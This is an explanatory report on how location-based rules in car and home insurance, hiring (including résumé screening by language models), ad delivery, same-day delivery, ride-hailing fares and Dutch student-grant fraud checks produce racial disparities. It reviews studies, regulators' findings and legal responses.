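The main objection came from James Lynch, chief actuary of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry group. In *Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible* (2017), he argued that the study compared one driver's price with the losses of everyone in the ZIP code. If people in a minority ZIP code drive half as far as people elsewhere, their average losses will be lower, but a teacher who drives a lot would be just as risky there as anywhere else and should pay the same.

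ProPublica and *Consumer Reports* replied that they had compared average prices between ZIP codes with similar losses and found consistent results for more than 40 types of driver (Insurance Journal, *ProPublica, Consumer Reports Hit Back, Cite ‘Errors’ in Industry Criticism*, 2017).

The reply doesn't remove the problem. Two ZIP codes could both cost insurers $200 per car each year. In one, people might drive 10,000 miles at a cost of 2 cents a mile. In the other, they might drive only 5,000 miles, but on roads twice as dangerous, at a cost of 4 cents a mile. The teacher's 13,000 miles would cost $260 in the first and $520 in the second, so an insurer would have good reason to charge more in the second. Testing other imaginary drivers wouldn't help, because the study would still compare their prices with the losses of the people who actually live there.

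This could explain the racial gap only if drivers in minority ZIP codes were safer or drove less, on average, than drivers in white ZIP codes with the same losses. Shorter driving distances could lower their risk, but credit scores would tend to have the opposite effect, because insurers treat low scores as a sign of risk and minority drivers have lower scores on average. Nobody in the dispute measured the net effect.

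Lynch also objected that the study ignored differences in policy limits, the most an insurer will pay for an accident. If drivers in minority ZIP codes buy less coverage, insurers will pay out less there for the same crashes, and the area will look safer than it is. This is a reasonable concern for Illinois, Missouri and Texas. It doesn't apply to California, whose data include payouts only up to the minimum coverage. The study found fewer gaps in California, but the state also regulates prices more strictly, so this doesn't show that policy limits caused the gaps elsewhere.

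Chance may account for some of the results too. In California, Missouri and Texas, gaps appeared only in the ZIP codes with the highest losses, because prices rose with losses in minority areas but stayed about the same in whiter ones. Many of the whiter ZIP codes with high losses may be small places that had a few bad years. An insurer would be right to give those years less weight, but its lower prices would then look like a bargain for white drivers in the study. California's figures already include a correction for small populations, so this explanation is weaker there.

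Average losses explained little of the variation in prices. For Allstate Fire and Casualty in Illinois, they explained 13 percent of the variation among minority ZIP codes and 23 percent among the others. ProPublica took such low figures as a sign that prices had little to do with risk, but they could equally mean that three years of losses are a noisy measure of risk.

### What California's regulator found

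The California Department of Insurance at first called the study's method flawed, because one insurer's losses in a ZIP code can differ from the industry average. ProPublica could check this for one company, Nationwide, which had disclosed its own losses in a 2015 filing. Using those losses, ProPublica found that Nationwide's Allied subsidiary charged 21 percent more in minority ZIP codes than in others with similar losses. The gap was smaller, at 14 percent, when ProPublica used industry losses.

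The department then based a new way of reviewing prices on ProPublica's method. In September 2017, it required Nationwide and USAA to change their prices, according to Consumer Watchdog's *California Regulators Require Auto Insurers To Adjust Rates*. Both had misapplied the rules for territories with little data. Nationwide had made a "procedural error" in grouping neighbouring ZIP codes, and USAA had not used the latest industry figures. As a result, their prices were too low in some riskier, mostly white rural areas.

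The department said the changes would largely erase the racial gaps at the two companies. But its spokeswoman said staff had found no sign of "valid legal issues", and the department didn't examine past prices. Nationwide denied that its new prices were connected to the investigation.

This is the clearest evidence that part of a racial gap came from pricing choices rather than risk. It doesn't show that either insurer tried to infer race. The regulators' account suggests that part of the gap came from the grouping of thinly populated areas, which happened to be whiter.

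### Earlier evidence from Missouri and Los Angeles

Other US studies disagree about how much race matters once researchers account for risk. In 1998, researchers at the University of South Carolina found no evidence of racial discrimination in Missouri car insurance. They used insurers' losses by ZIP code but didn't look at individual companies, so averaging could have hidden high prices at some insurers.

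In *Redlining or risk?*, Ong and Stoll (2007) studied how car insurance prices vary by neighbourhood in Los Angeles. They combined neighbourhood data with quotes for an identical driver and compared the influence of local risks with that of local race and income. A neighbourhood's social make-up still predicted prices after they accounted for risk, which could reflect redlining or risks that their measures missed.

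Price quotes don't show whether an insurer avoids some people altogether. Bill Corley, a Black agent who joined Farmers in Los Angeles in 1977, told ProPublica that managers intimidated agents who signed up too many customers in low-income areas. About half of the estimated $1 billion in losses from businesses and homes destroyed in the city's 1992 riots was uninsured. The state's insurance commissioner blamed redlining, though poverty could explain part of that figure.

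### The UK "ethnicity penalty"

In 2022 the British charity Citizens Advice reported that people of colour were paying about £250 a year more than white people for car insurance. It also commissioned 649 test quotes, using six imaginary customers in eight postcodes (Claims Magazine, 2022). Quotes were at least £280 higher in postcodes where most residents were people of colour. Citizens Advice found that crime, deprivation, road accidents and population density could not explain the difference, which it called an "ethnicity penalty".

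In The Independent's *Motorists paying ‘ethnicity penalty’ for car insurance, says Citizens Advice*, the Association of British Insurers responded that two people in the same postcode pay the same premium whatever their ethnicity, all else being equal. That answers the charge that insurers use ethnicity directly, but not the charge that they overprice certain postcodes. However, eight postcodes are far too few to separate the effects of several overlapping risks.

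The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British insurers, published a much larger study in December 2025, *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*. Barakov, Barrett and colleagues analysed 6.1 million policies from 2019 to early 2024 and matched each one to the ethnic make-up of a census area with 1,000 to 3,000 residents. They also had the insurer's own estimate of expected claims for each policy, which outside researchers lack.

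Before adjustment, the price gap was about as large as Citizens Advice had said, almost £300 in Luton. The researchers then adjusted for expected claims, the customer's age, the insurer, several policy features and whether the area was urban. The last column below shows how much higher premiums remained than in a hypothetical area where everyone was white.

| Place | Residents from minority ethnic backgrounds | Average premium | Unexplained difference |
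|---|---|---|---|
| Ipswich | 6% | £356 | £4 |
| Bradford | 21% | £543 | £13 |
| West London | 38% | £767 | £24 |
| Luton | 43% | £627 | £28 |

Even in Luton, the unexplained part was less than 5 percent of the premium. It could reflect overheads, or a margin that insurers add where they have little data. The Financial Conduct Authority concluded that differences in risk "overwhelmingly" explain the differences in price.

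The result depends on insurers' estimates of claims being right. If an insurer overestimated claims in areas with many minority residents, accounting for its estimate would hide the overcharge. Barakov and colleagues compared expected with actual claims to check. Insurers overestimated claims on average, but by a similar amount nearly everywhere, and by a smaller percentage in areas with more minority residents. This is reassuring, but 53 percent of the figures for actual claims were missing or zero, and the researchers often couldn't tell which zeros were genuine.

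The study also can't rule out that insurers' estimates of claims use location as a proxy. Like the lender's predictions for Northside and Southside, an estimate can be correct for an area as a whole even if the area serves as a proxy for some characteristic of the people who live there. The study does show that British insurers weren't adding a large charge on top of the claims they expected.

Citizens Advice has since accepted that risk largely explains the differences. In a July 2026 letter to Parliament, the charity said it was disappointed that nobody had followed up with help for people facing high prices, according to a summary in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Citizens Advice on consumer finance follow-up* (2026). Income is part of its concern. Barrow Cadbury Trust's *Driving Change* (2025) reports that low-income households can pay over £300 a year extra for car insurance,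 and almost £400 if they pay monthly.

### Home insurance in 2026

The largest recent US study is *Redlined* (Cornelissen, Heller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group. It compared 2024 home insurance prices in ZIP codes across the country. Every quote was for the same imaginary home, 20 years old with a rebuilding cost of $350,000, and an owner with average credit.

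The Consumer Federation of America calculates in *Black and Hispanic Homeowners Pay Hundreds of Dollars More Annually* (2026) that owners in mostly Black ZIP codes would pay 16 percent more for insurance than owners in mostly white ones, or about $500 a year. Owners in mostly Hispanic ZIP codes would pay 30 percent more, or about $950 a year. Over a 30-year mortgage, the differences add up to $15,000 and $28,500.

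The quotes isolate the effect of the address because the house and the owner never change, but they don't show whether the address costs the insurer more. According to CNHI's *Homeowners of color pay higher insurance costs*, the gaps remained after the researchers accounted for environmental risk. But claims also depend on theft, fire protection and local repair costs, so environmental risk is a less complete control than the expected claims the FCA had for cars.

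The premium gap between Hispanic and white areas varied widely between states. Rabb (2026), in *Hispanic Neighborhoods in Florida Pay Much Higher Premiums, Consumer Group Says*, reports that Hispanic areas paid 58 percent more in Florida, or $5,014 a year, but only 4 percent more in California. In Texas, they paid 6 percent less. Local hazards or state rules must matter a good deal, because a uniform penalty for Hispanic neighbourhoods would have raised premiums in Texas too. In Florida, many Hispanic residents live in and around Miami, which is highly exposed to hurricanes. The state's insurance regulator rejected the suggestion that racial discrimination explains the difference.

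### Is a price fair if it matches expected claims?

Actuaries generally call a price fair if it matches the expected cost of insuring the customer. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, a trade group, defends this standard in *Matching Rate to Risk*. Most state insurance laws use a similar standard, forbidding price differences that don't reflect differences in expected losses and expenses. On this view, charging everyone the same price would be unfair because people in areas that cost less to insure would subsidize people in areas that cost more.

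An insurer, like a lender, can charge more to customers who seem unlikely to shop around, regardless of their risk. This practice is known as *price optimisation*. More than a dozen US states had restricted it by 2017, and Maryland's regulator banned it as "unfairly discriminatory".

One complaint critics make about prices that match average claims is that careful drivers pay for careless neighbours in the same territory. Insurers can reply that they give careful drivers a discount, and that even a careful driver can be hit by someone else or have a car stolen. This reply is convincing for risks that come from the place itself. It is weaker where the territory factor reflects differences between drivers that the insurer hasn't measured, because careful drivers then pay for other people's habits.

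The second complaint is that the claims behind the prices arose from unfair conditions. Access Magazine linked high accident and claim rates in poor, minority neighbourhoods of Los Angeles to traffic generated elsewhere. Residents pay more because other people drive through. Real Estate News' *Homeowners insurance ‘redlining’ demands scrutiny, report says* (2026) reports the Consumer Federation's argument that the data behind home insurance prices reflect past discrimination.

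An actuary can accept all of this and still say that the claims are real and somebody has to pay them. Lowering prices in these neighbourhoods would mean higher prices elsewhere, a public subsidy, or insurers that stop selling in these neighbourhoods. Better claims data would not settle the disagreement over who should bear the cost. But the cost does fall unequally, as ProPublica found that car insurance quotes came to 11 percent of household income in mostly minority ZIP codes and 5 percent in mostly white ones.

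### Testing rules in Colorado and New York

Two states have gone beyond the traditional standard by asking insurers to look for racial gaps. Colorado's 2021 law, SB21-169, covers predictive models and outside consumer data, including location. It bars insurers from using them if they correlate with race or another protected attribute, that group does worse as a result, and the harm is out of proportion to how closely they track losses and costs. A territory price that closely matched expected claims would therefore probably be legal, even if it produced a large racial gap.

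The law left the testing details to later regulations. Under a 2023 draft for life insurance, companies would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare approvals and prices between groups after controlling for a few permitted factors. A statistically significant gap of 5 percentage points in approvals, or 5 percent in price, would lead to further tests of the outside data. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) still described Colorado's testing framework as a draft. The state has final rules on how insurers must oversee and document their models, and in 2025 it extended those rules from life insurance to car and health insurance.

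In 2024, New York's financial regulator issued Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, which gives guidance on existing law to insurers that use artificial intelligence or outside consumer data to accept or price customers. Insurers should first check whether their methods disproportionately harm a protected group. If they do, the insurer should look for a legitimate explanation and, if it finds one, still search for a less discriminatory alternative. An accurate territory price might therefore not be enough in New York if another method worked as well with a smaller gap between groups.

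Insurers rarely know their customers' race, so both approaches allow them to estimate it. Using data on North Carolina voters and car insurance prices, Xin and colleagues found that errors in these estimates can make a racial gap in prices look smaller or larger than it is. Territorial prices are especially hard to test because a driver's address affects both the price and the estimate of race. For example, if the method labels Black drivers in white suburbs with low premiums as white, the drivers it labels as Black will live disproportionately in areas with high premiums, and the test will exaggerate the gap.

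## Does an applicant's address affect who gets hired?

In an experiment in Washington, DC, employers filling low-wage jobs were less likely to call back applicants who lived far from the job, but showed no clear preference for applicants from affluent neighbourhoods. Much less is known about how addresses affect hiring software, because researchers have tested language models many times on applicants' names but hardly at all on their addresses.

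### Why employers care about distance

Staff who live near their work tend to stay longer. Evolv, an American company that analysed workforce data for large employers, reported in 2013 that people living within five miles of work had the longest median tenure, 20 percent longer than the group with the shortest. Its customer Xerox ran call centres and expected to replace 20,000 workers that year. The head of recruiting for the call centres told MIT Technology Review (2013) that Xerox lost money on employees who left within six months because of what it spent training them. According to Planetizen's *Drive Till You Disqualify*, Xerox also learned that previous experience, which it used to screen for, had no bearing on productivity or retention.

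Long commutes may also make people less reliable. Phillips (2018), in *Do Low-Wage Employers Discriminate Against Applicants with Long Commutes?*, cites German research estimating that cutting an average commute from nine miles to zero would reduce absences by 15 to 20 percent.

If the commute itself makes people quit, a model that uses distance is not using it as a proxy for race in the strict sense. But a correlation between distance and tenure doesn't show that the commute is the cause. People who live far from a call centre may also have less reliable childcare or more debt, and distance would then partly be a proxy for those facts if they are missing from the data.

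A preference for applicants with short commutes disadvantages groups that live far from the jobs. In Washington, low-wage jobs cluster in the centre, while many low-wage workers live in the far south-east of the city. Phillips calculated that the average Black resident lives 10.8 miles from a randomly chosen low-wage job in the metropolitan area, compared with 9.9 miles for the average white resident. The correlation between a neighbourhood's share of low-wage workers and its distance from jobs is 0.70 in Washington but only 0.27 in Chicago. Where poorer neighbourhoods surround the centre, the same preference could help their residents get jobs downtown but hurt their chances at a suburban warehouse.

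Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that Evolv had found distance to be one of the best predictors of turnover. The company reportedly stopped considering it because residential segregation could make it highly correlated with race. Other companies kept using it. Technical.ly, also drawing on Barocas, reported that Evolv asked Xerox to drop the variable. It is unclear from these accounts whether Evolv changed its own model or advised a customer, and neither gives figures for the effect on turnover or on who got hired.

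An employer can also reduce the role of distance by changing what the model predicts. Barocas and Selbst point out that a "good" employee has no fixed definition, and that some definitions disadvantage protected groups more than others. A home address may be less useful for predicting how quickly someone will resolve customers' problems than for predicting how long they will stay in the job.

The FTC (2016), the US consumer protection agency, notes in a report on big data that an employer may not disfavour a protected group because data show its members tend to quit sooner. Distance is not a protected attribute, so a rule based on it would usually raise a question of disparate impact instead.

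### The Washington experiment

Between May and August 2014, Phillips and his team tested how employers respond to applicants' addresses by sending 2,260 fictitious résumés to 565 real vacancies that required only a high-school education. Each employer received four résumés, with addresses near the job or far from it, in poor or affluent neighbourhoods. Phillips matched the near and far addresses as closely as he could on neighbourhood income, education and racial make-up, then counted positive replies, such as requests for an interview.

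| Applicant's address | Average distance from the job | Callback rate |
|---|---|---|
| Near, affluent | 3.0 miles | 20.7% |
| Near, poor | 3.0 miles | 19.5% |
| Far, affluent | 5.3 miles | 17.7% |
| Far, poor | 5.8 miles | 17.0% |

On average, the callback rate was 2.7 percentage points (14 percent) lower for applications with far addresses. An extra two or three miles can mean a much longer journey for someone who takes the bus. The trip to a downtown office took 32 minutes from the most common near, poor address, but 77 minutes and a change of bus from the most common far, poor address.

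Phillips estimated that each additional mile between an applicant's home and the job lowered the callback rate by 1.1 percentage points. The rate was 6 points lower for applicants with stereotypically Black names than for others, about the same reduction as living five and a half miles further away.

The distance penalty could widen the racial gap in hiring even if employers treated all applicants at the same distance alike. Black residents live 0.9 miles further from low-wage jobs on average, which at 1.1 percentage points per mile would lower their callback rate by about 1 point. That would add roughly 17 percent to the gap that names alone produce. The calculation assumes that the penalty per mile is the same at ten miles as at five, but nearly all the addresses in the experiment were within about seven miles of the job, and callbacks rose slightly among the most distant 5 percent. It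 also doesn't account for which jobs people choose to apply for.

The distance effect is fairly convincing, though its size is uncertain. By chance, the résumés with far addresses were 6 percentage points more likely to have Black names. When Phillips adjusted for names and other details, the penalty fell to 2.4 points and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. He also compared the same address when it was near one job and far from another, which rules out fixed features of the neighbourhood, such as its reputation, as the cause. This gave a penalty of 7.4 points, which was statistically significant but much less precisely estimated.

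These employers do not seem to have used distance to guess applicants' race. The white share of residents was, on average, 40 percentage points lower in the poor neighbourhoods than in the affluent ones. If employers were mainly using addresses to infer race or class, applicants from the poor neighbourhoods should have received clearly fewer callbacks than applicants from affluent neighbourhoods the same distance away. Their callback rate was only 1 percentage point lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But Phillips chose the sample size to detect effects of about 3.6 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a smaller neighbourhood penalty.

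### Why other experiments disagree about neighbourhoods

In 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment on racial discrimination in Boston and Chicago. They also assigned addresses at random and found that employers replied more often to applicants from richer neighbourhoods. Phillips puts the difference at 1.8 percentage points for a doubling of neighbourhood income. Because Bertrand and Mullainathan were studying race, they did not control for distance from the job, so the difference may partly reflect a preference for applicants with short commutes.

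Phillips used the omitted-variable formula to estimate how much of the result distance could explain. In Washington, doubling a neighbourhood's income goes with being 1.08 miles closer to the jobs in the experiment. Adding the direct effect of income to the effect of distance gives

0.6 + 1.1 × 1.08 ≈ 1.8 points

By this estimate, distance accounts for two-thirds of the neighbourhood effect. The exact match with the earlier result is probably partly luck, since the 0.6 is not statistically distinguishable from zero and the relationship between income and distance differs in Chicago.

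A British experiment by Tunstall and colleagues, published in 2013, fits Phillips's explanation. They compared applicants from poor neighbourhoods with applicants from "bland" ones at similar distances from the job and found similar callback rates. However, the poor and bland neighbourhoods differed less than the poor and affluent parts of Washington, so employers had less to react to. A French experiment on accounting jobs also found that the applicant's town made no difference.

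Neighbourhood reputation may matter more in decisions other than hiring. Phillips cites an experiment in Paris in which people applying for housing did better with addresses in more affluent neighbourhoods. A landlord has little reason to care how far a tenant currently lives from the flat, so commuting distance is less likely to explain this result.

### Language models that read résumés

Employers are beginning to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to screen and rank applicants. Researchers could easily test whether an applicant's neighbourhood affects how these models treat them by submitting the same résumé with different addresses. The main résumé tests of 2026 did not vary the address, and most changed the applicant's name or other signs of ethnicity and gender instead.

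The name tests suggest that newer models do not show the bias against Black applicants that experiments have found among human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 24,024 paired applications to test each of 14 models. Every model released in 2024 or later either treated Black and white names equally or favoured the Black names, by up to 3.01 percentage points.

Earlier results were less favourable. For *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An, Huang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious résumés for entry-level jobs. If an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80 out of 100, Black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to get a job than similar white men, and Black women 1.7 points more likely. The penalty for Black men appeared smaller for applicants in California and New York than for those in Florida, Georgia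 and Texas. This suggests that location can change how a model responds to a name, but five states are too few to show why. The researchers did not vary applicants' home addresses within a state.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of an applicant's address. Arcuschin and colleagues gave seven language models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, 1,336 résumés paired with a job description and asked whether to interview each candidate. Another model suggested features that might affect the decision and rewrote the résumés to add or remove them. One change placed the applicant's address either in the job's city or in a distant country. The local address raised the acceptance rate by 20 percentage points, compared with shifts of about 3 to 5 points for gender and race. Arcuschin and colleagues don't say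 which model produced the 20-point result.

A distant country raises questions about visas, relocation and time zones, so the 20 points don't measure the effect of moving across town. Arcuschin and colleagues designed the study to find influences that models leave out of their written reasoning. They excluded this result from their list of hidden biases because the reasoning mentioned location whenever the change reversed a decision. The same filter would remove a penalty for a distant neighbourhood if a model justified it by the commute, even if the penalty fell mostly on one racial group.

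Other researchers have tested what a résumé still reveals after an employer removes names and contact details. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,000 variants of 100 neutral résumés for Singapore's job market. The models could infer ethnicity from just the languages an applicant listed, and hobbies and activities helped them infer gender. *Beyond the Name* (2026) used 620 résumés to test whether nine models could recover an applicant's cultural background without relying on language. The models scored perfectly when the clues were prominent and differed meaningfully only when the clues were faint. Deleting the address therefore doesn't make a résumé anonymous, and a local school or volunteer group could still reveal roughly where someone lives.

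*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), a November audit, also removed contact details before testing. It varied gender, ethnicity and world region, such as North America or Sub-Saharan Africa, but not neighbourhood.

Tests based on names or ethnicity cannot replace an address test, because a model could penalise distance without inferring anything about race. It might slightly favour Black names and still rank many Black applicants lower because they live further from the office. Repeating Phillips's design with language models would separate these effects by giving each model the same résumé with four addresses (near and poor, near and affluent, far and poor, far and affluent) for jobs in different parts of a city.

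### Who sees the advert

Location can also affect hiring before anyone applies. An employer advertising on Facebook could once choose which ZIP codes saw a job advert, and so leave out mostly Black areas without mentioning race. In March 2019, Facebook settled lawsuits brought by civil rights groups, including the National Fair Housing Alliance and the American Civil Liberties Union. Facebook agreed to stop advertisers in the United States from targeting adverts for jobs, housing and credit by ZIP code, age or gender. Advertisers could still choose an area, but it had to extend at least 15 miles from a given address or city centre.

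A circle that size around central Washington would include every address in Phillips's experiment, so a downtown employer could no longer exclude the city's south-east. But an employer in an outer suburb could still draw a circle that missed much of the city.

The new rules limited the audience an advertiser could choose, but Facebook's software still decided which people in that audience saw the advert. Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues tested this software in *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019) by buying job adverts with identical targeting. In the most extreme cases, adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 72 percent white and 90 percent male, while adverts for taxi jobs reached one that was 75 percent Black. Facebook did not report viewers' race, so the researchers used voter records to build audiences with Black voters in some regions and white voters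 in others, then worked out the racial split from the regions where the adverts appeared.

Removing ZIP codes from another Facebook tool didn't prevent skewed audiences either. The tool found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers or employees. After the settlement, Facebook introduced a version that did not use age, gender or ZIP code. Sapiezynski and colleagues gave this version lists deliberately skewed by race, gender or age, and the audiences it produced were skewed in the same ways. Other information about users must have partly reflected these traits.

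Facebook's parent company, Meta, agreed to retire the tool in a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department over housing adverts. It also agreed to build a system to bring the mix of people who see an advert closer to the mix eligible to see it. To measure racial differences, the system uses BISG, which estimates race from surnames and places of residence. Meta had already barred advertisers from using ZIP codes to target adverts, but it uses location itself to reduce racial skew in their delivery.

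## What happens when location decides who gets a service, a price or an inspection?

Location-based rules have led to slower deliveries, more police attention and more fraud inspections in minority neighbourhoods, often with no sign that anyone chose location because of race. The best-documented case comes from the Netherlands, where auditors traced nearly 250,000 students through the process from risk scoring to inspectors' visits. In most other cases, outsiders could see the geographic pattern but not the reasons for it.

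### Same-day delivery

In April 2016, Bloomberg mapped the ZIP codes where Amazon Prime members could get free same-day delivery. In Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, Black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live in an area with the service, according to MIT Technology Review (2016). Members in the excluded areas paid the same $99 a year as everyone else.

The gaps differed between cities. Business Insider's *Some Amazon Prime services seem to exclude many predominantly black zip codes* reports that Amazon served Chicago's mostly white northern neighbourhoods but not the South Side, and every borough of New York except the Bronx. It delivered everywhere in Seattle. In Boston, it left out the three ZIP codes of Roxbury but served the areas around them. Roxbury was about 59 percent Black and 15 percent white, according to Boston Magazine's *Amazon Offers Same-Day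 Delivery Everywhere in Boston*. Its white residents lost out too, as did non-Roma residents when a Bulgarian electricity company mounted meters out of reach in a mostly Roma district.

Amazon's spokesman told Bloomberg that demographics played no role in where the company offered same-day delivery. According to GeekWire, the company said it started with ZIP codes where many people already had Prime. Bloomberg found no evidence that Amazon considered race. The Map Room's *Amazon, Race, and Same-Day Delivery* adds that distance to the nearest warehouse also mattered, but points out that the data behind such choices are not racially neutral.

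If Amazon's account is right, it would also have skipped a white ZIP code with few members, so it was not using location as a proxy for race in the strict sense. A membership rule can still produce a large racial gap. Like the lender's cutoff for Northside and Southside, it can turn a small difference between two areas into service for one and none for the other. Poorer households are less likely to spend $99 on a subscription, but Saxena and colleagues report that income differences alone could not explain the gaps Bloomberg found.

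Distance is a poor explanation for Roxbury's exclusion, because Amazon's drivers were already delivering on every side of it. Low Prime membership could be the reason, but outsiders can't check that without membership figures for each ZIP code. Membership may also have been low partly because Prime was worth less there.

Amazon said it would eventually reach every ZIP code in its same-day cities, but gave no timetable. *Reflections on Amazon same-day delivery excluding Roxbury*, a 2018 blog post, quotes Bloomberg's observation that Amazon had announced 12 new same-day cities since February without filling the gaps in the old ones. Five days after the story appeared, the company agreed to serve all of Boston, as Darrow (2016) reported in *Amazon Prime Relents on Same-Day Delivery to Roxbury*. It later announced service for other excluded areas. The quick reversal suggests that delivering to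 Roxbury was already practical.

### Ride-hailing fares in Chicago

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft set fares with software that responds to supply and demand. Chicago requires them to publish anonymised trip records. In 2021 the computer scientists Akshat Pandey and Aylin Caliskan compared the fares for about 100 million of these trips with neighbourhood census data. According to a summary by Saxena and colleagues, trips to or from neighbourhoods with more non-white residents or more poverty tended to cost more.

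Both differences were about 0.3 standard deviations, so fares in the groups being compared overlapped a lot. If fares followed a bell curve, a random trip from the more expensive group would cost more than a random trip from the other group about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference.

Pandey and Caliskan also found higher fares in neighbourhoods with younger and better-educated residents, and the effect was about twice as large for age as for race. Young graduates may use ride-hailing a lot, and they are not an obvious target for discrimination. Software that raised prices wherever many people wanted a ride and few drivers were nearby could produce all of these patterns without inferring anything about the residents.

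Trip length is another possible explanation. If every trip costs $3 plus $1.50 a mile, a two-mile trip costs $3.00 a mile and a ten-mile trip costs $1.80 a mile. If people in one neighbourhood mostly take short rides to a train station, they will seem to pay a higher rate even though the pricing formula is the same for everyone. A better test would compare trips of the same length, at the same time of day and with the same number of drivers nearby.

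Controlling for the number of drivers might hide discrimination. If drivers avoid a Black neighbourhood out of prejudice, fewer cars will be available there and the price will rise. The trip records also don't identify riders, so some of the people who paid more in minority neighbourhoods may have been white visitors.

### Student grants in the Netherlands

Dutch students who live away from their parents get a larger grant. In 2024, vocational students received €296.51 a month if they lived away and €90.85 if they lived at home, which gives some students a reason to register a false address. Between 2012 and 2023, the student-finance agency DUO used a risk score to help decide whose address to check. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) explains how the score worked.

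The score ran from 0 to 180 and used only three facts: the student's age, type of education, and distance from their parents' address. DUO calculated the distance from postcodes and grouped it into bands, the furthest being 50 to 500 kilometres. Younger students and those registered closer to their parents got more points. DUO then weighted the score by type of education, using 1.2 for the two lowest vocational levels, 1.1 for the two above them, 1 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university.

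A score of 60 or more counted as high risk. If a student's age and distance were worth 60 points, the education weight would raise the score to 72 (high risk) for someone at the lowest vocational levels and lower it to 48 (average risk) for someone at university.

DUO's staff wrote these rules without machine learning. The Dutch data protection authority later found that the rules were based on "experience and common sense" and had no objective justification, DataGuidance reports.

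Distance is plausibly connected to this kind of fraud. A student who claims to have moved 300 metres from their parents may well not have moved, whatever their background. But young people from some minority groups are more likely to settle near their parents. Amnesty International cites figures showing that, on average, this is true of people with Turkish-Dutch and Moroccan-Dutch parents.

Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), which DUO commissioned, measured the connection between students' distance from their parents and their migration background, using group-level data from the national statistics office. It counted students as having a non-European migration background if they or a parent were born outside Europe. In 2014, this group made up 42 percent of grant recipients who lived within a kilometre of their parents but in a different postcode, and 11 percent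 of those who lived 50 to 500 kilometres away.

How well distance from parents predicted a student's background depended on the type of education. At the two lowest vocational levels, students with a non-European background made up 57.5 percent of those living within a kilometre of their parents and 53.5 percent of those living furthest away. For these students, distance added very little information about background beyond what their education already provided.

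The disparity grew at each stage of the 2014 process:

| Group of students in 2014 | Share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|
| All recipients of the larger grant | 22.0% |
| Scored as high risk | 31.2% |
| Scored as very high risk | 43.5% |
| Selected by staff for a check | 63.2% |

Students with a non-European background were twice as likely as students of Dutch origin to score as high or very high risk, but 6.2 times as likely to be selected for a check. If staff had chosen at random from the students in those two risk categories, the ratio for checks would also have been about 2, so much of the disparity arose after the students were scored.

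Staff worked through the list by hand and considered distance again, along with facts such as whether a student lived with relatives and how many people shared the home. They usually skipped student houses. Amnesty International notes that students from minority groups can find it harder to get into these houses, because the existing tenants often choose who moves in. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice by individual officials, but it did not investigate how the manual stage produced such a large gap, so its audit doesn't show how much of the 6.2 came from distance.

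Missing location data can hide a disparity. In 2019, students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as Dutch-origin students to score as high risk. DUO often had no address for the parents of students who had themselves migrated to the Netherlands, so it put these students in an "unknown" category. Students born to non-European migrants were still overrepresented in the high-risk categories, and staff still selected students with a non-European background 3.6 times as often as Dutch-origin students.

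Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, found a similar pattern when they used software to sort the 2014 students into three clusters without using anyone's background. In the cluster that fared worst under DUO's score, 50 percent of students were high risk and an estimated 41 percent had a non-European background. In the cluster that fared best, the figures were 3 and 10 percent.

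Nobody knows whether students with a non-European background misused the grant more often, because DUO's random sample was too small to estimate the true rates. They were 3.0 times as likely as Dutch-origin students to get a visit that found nothing wrong. They made up a large share of the recorded misuse, but Algorithm Audit attributes this largely to the extra checks. If inspectors visit 300 students from one group and 100 from another, and a tenth of those visited in each group are cheating, they will record 30 cases in the first group and 10 in the second.

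### Apology and compensation

The score came to public attention in June 2023, when a group of Dutch news organisations asked lawyers about the students they had represented against DUO. Of the 376 clients, 367 had a migration background. The education minister stopped the system that month and ordered DUO to choose students at random instead. In March 2024, after an outside investigation, the government apologised for "indirect discrimination", and the minister repeated the apology in the lower house of parliament.

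The government told members of the Tweede Kamer that type of education had too weak a statistical link with misuse to justify its use as a predictor. DUO used the profile for eleven years without evaluating it.

In October 2024, a court overturned one of DUO's decisions. The court considered the evidence unlawful because DUO had selected the student in an indirectly discriminatory way, according to *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*, a letter to parliament from the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science. The government then decided to reverse every penalty resulting from the risk-based checks since 2012.

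Students will also receive compensation. In the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), the minister accepted that the state was liable. The state will offer €500 each to about 12,000 students who had a visit but no penalty, and €2,000 plus interest each to about 10,000 who had to pay a fine or return part of their grant. The scheme should cost about €80 million, roughly half of it for administration.

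Some of this money will go to students who cheated. The minister accepted this because the evidence against them was also obtained unlawfully. In April 2026, a member of parliament objected that rewarding fraud was unjust. Boomsma (2026), in *Motie van het lid Boomsma*, asked the government to make automatic offers only to people DUO had wrongly accused. To do that, DUO would have to use evidence it had obtained unlawfully to work out who was innocent.

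A state commission on discrimination went further in 2026 and advised the government to stop using data to profile people when it delivers public services. Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* reports that the commission recommended checking people at random or checking everyone. Random checks waste more visits than targeted ones if the profile is good at finding fraud, but they also show how common fraud is in each group, which DUO's targeted checks could not. DUO is working on a new system, and the minister has promised an independent review before it is used.

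### Predictive policing

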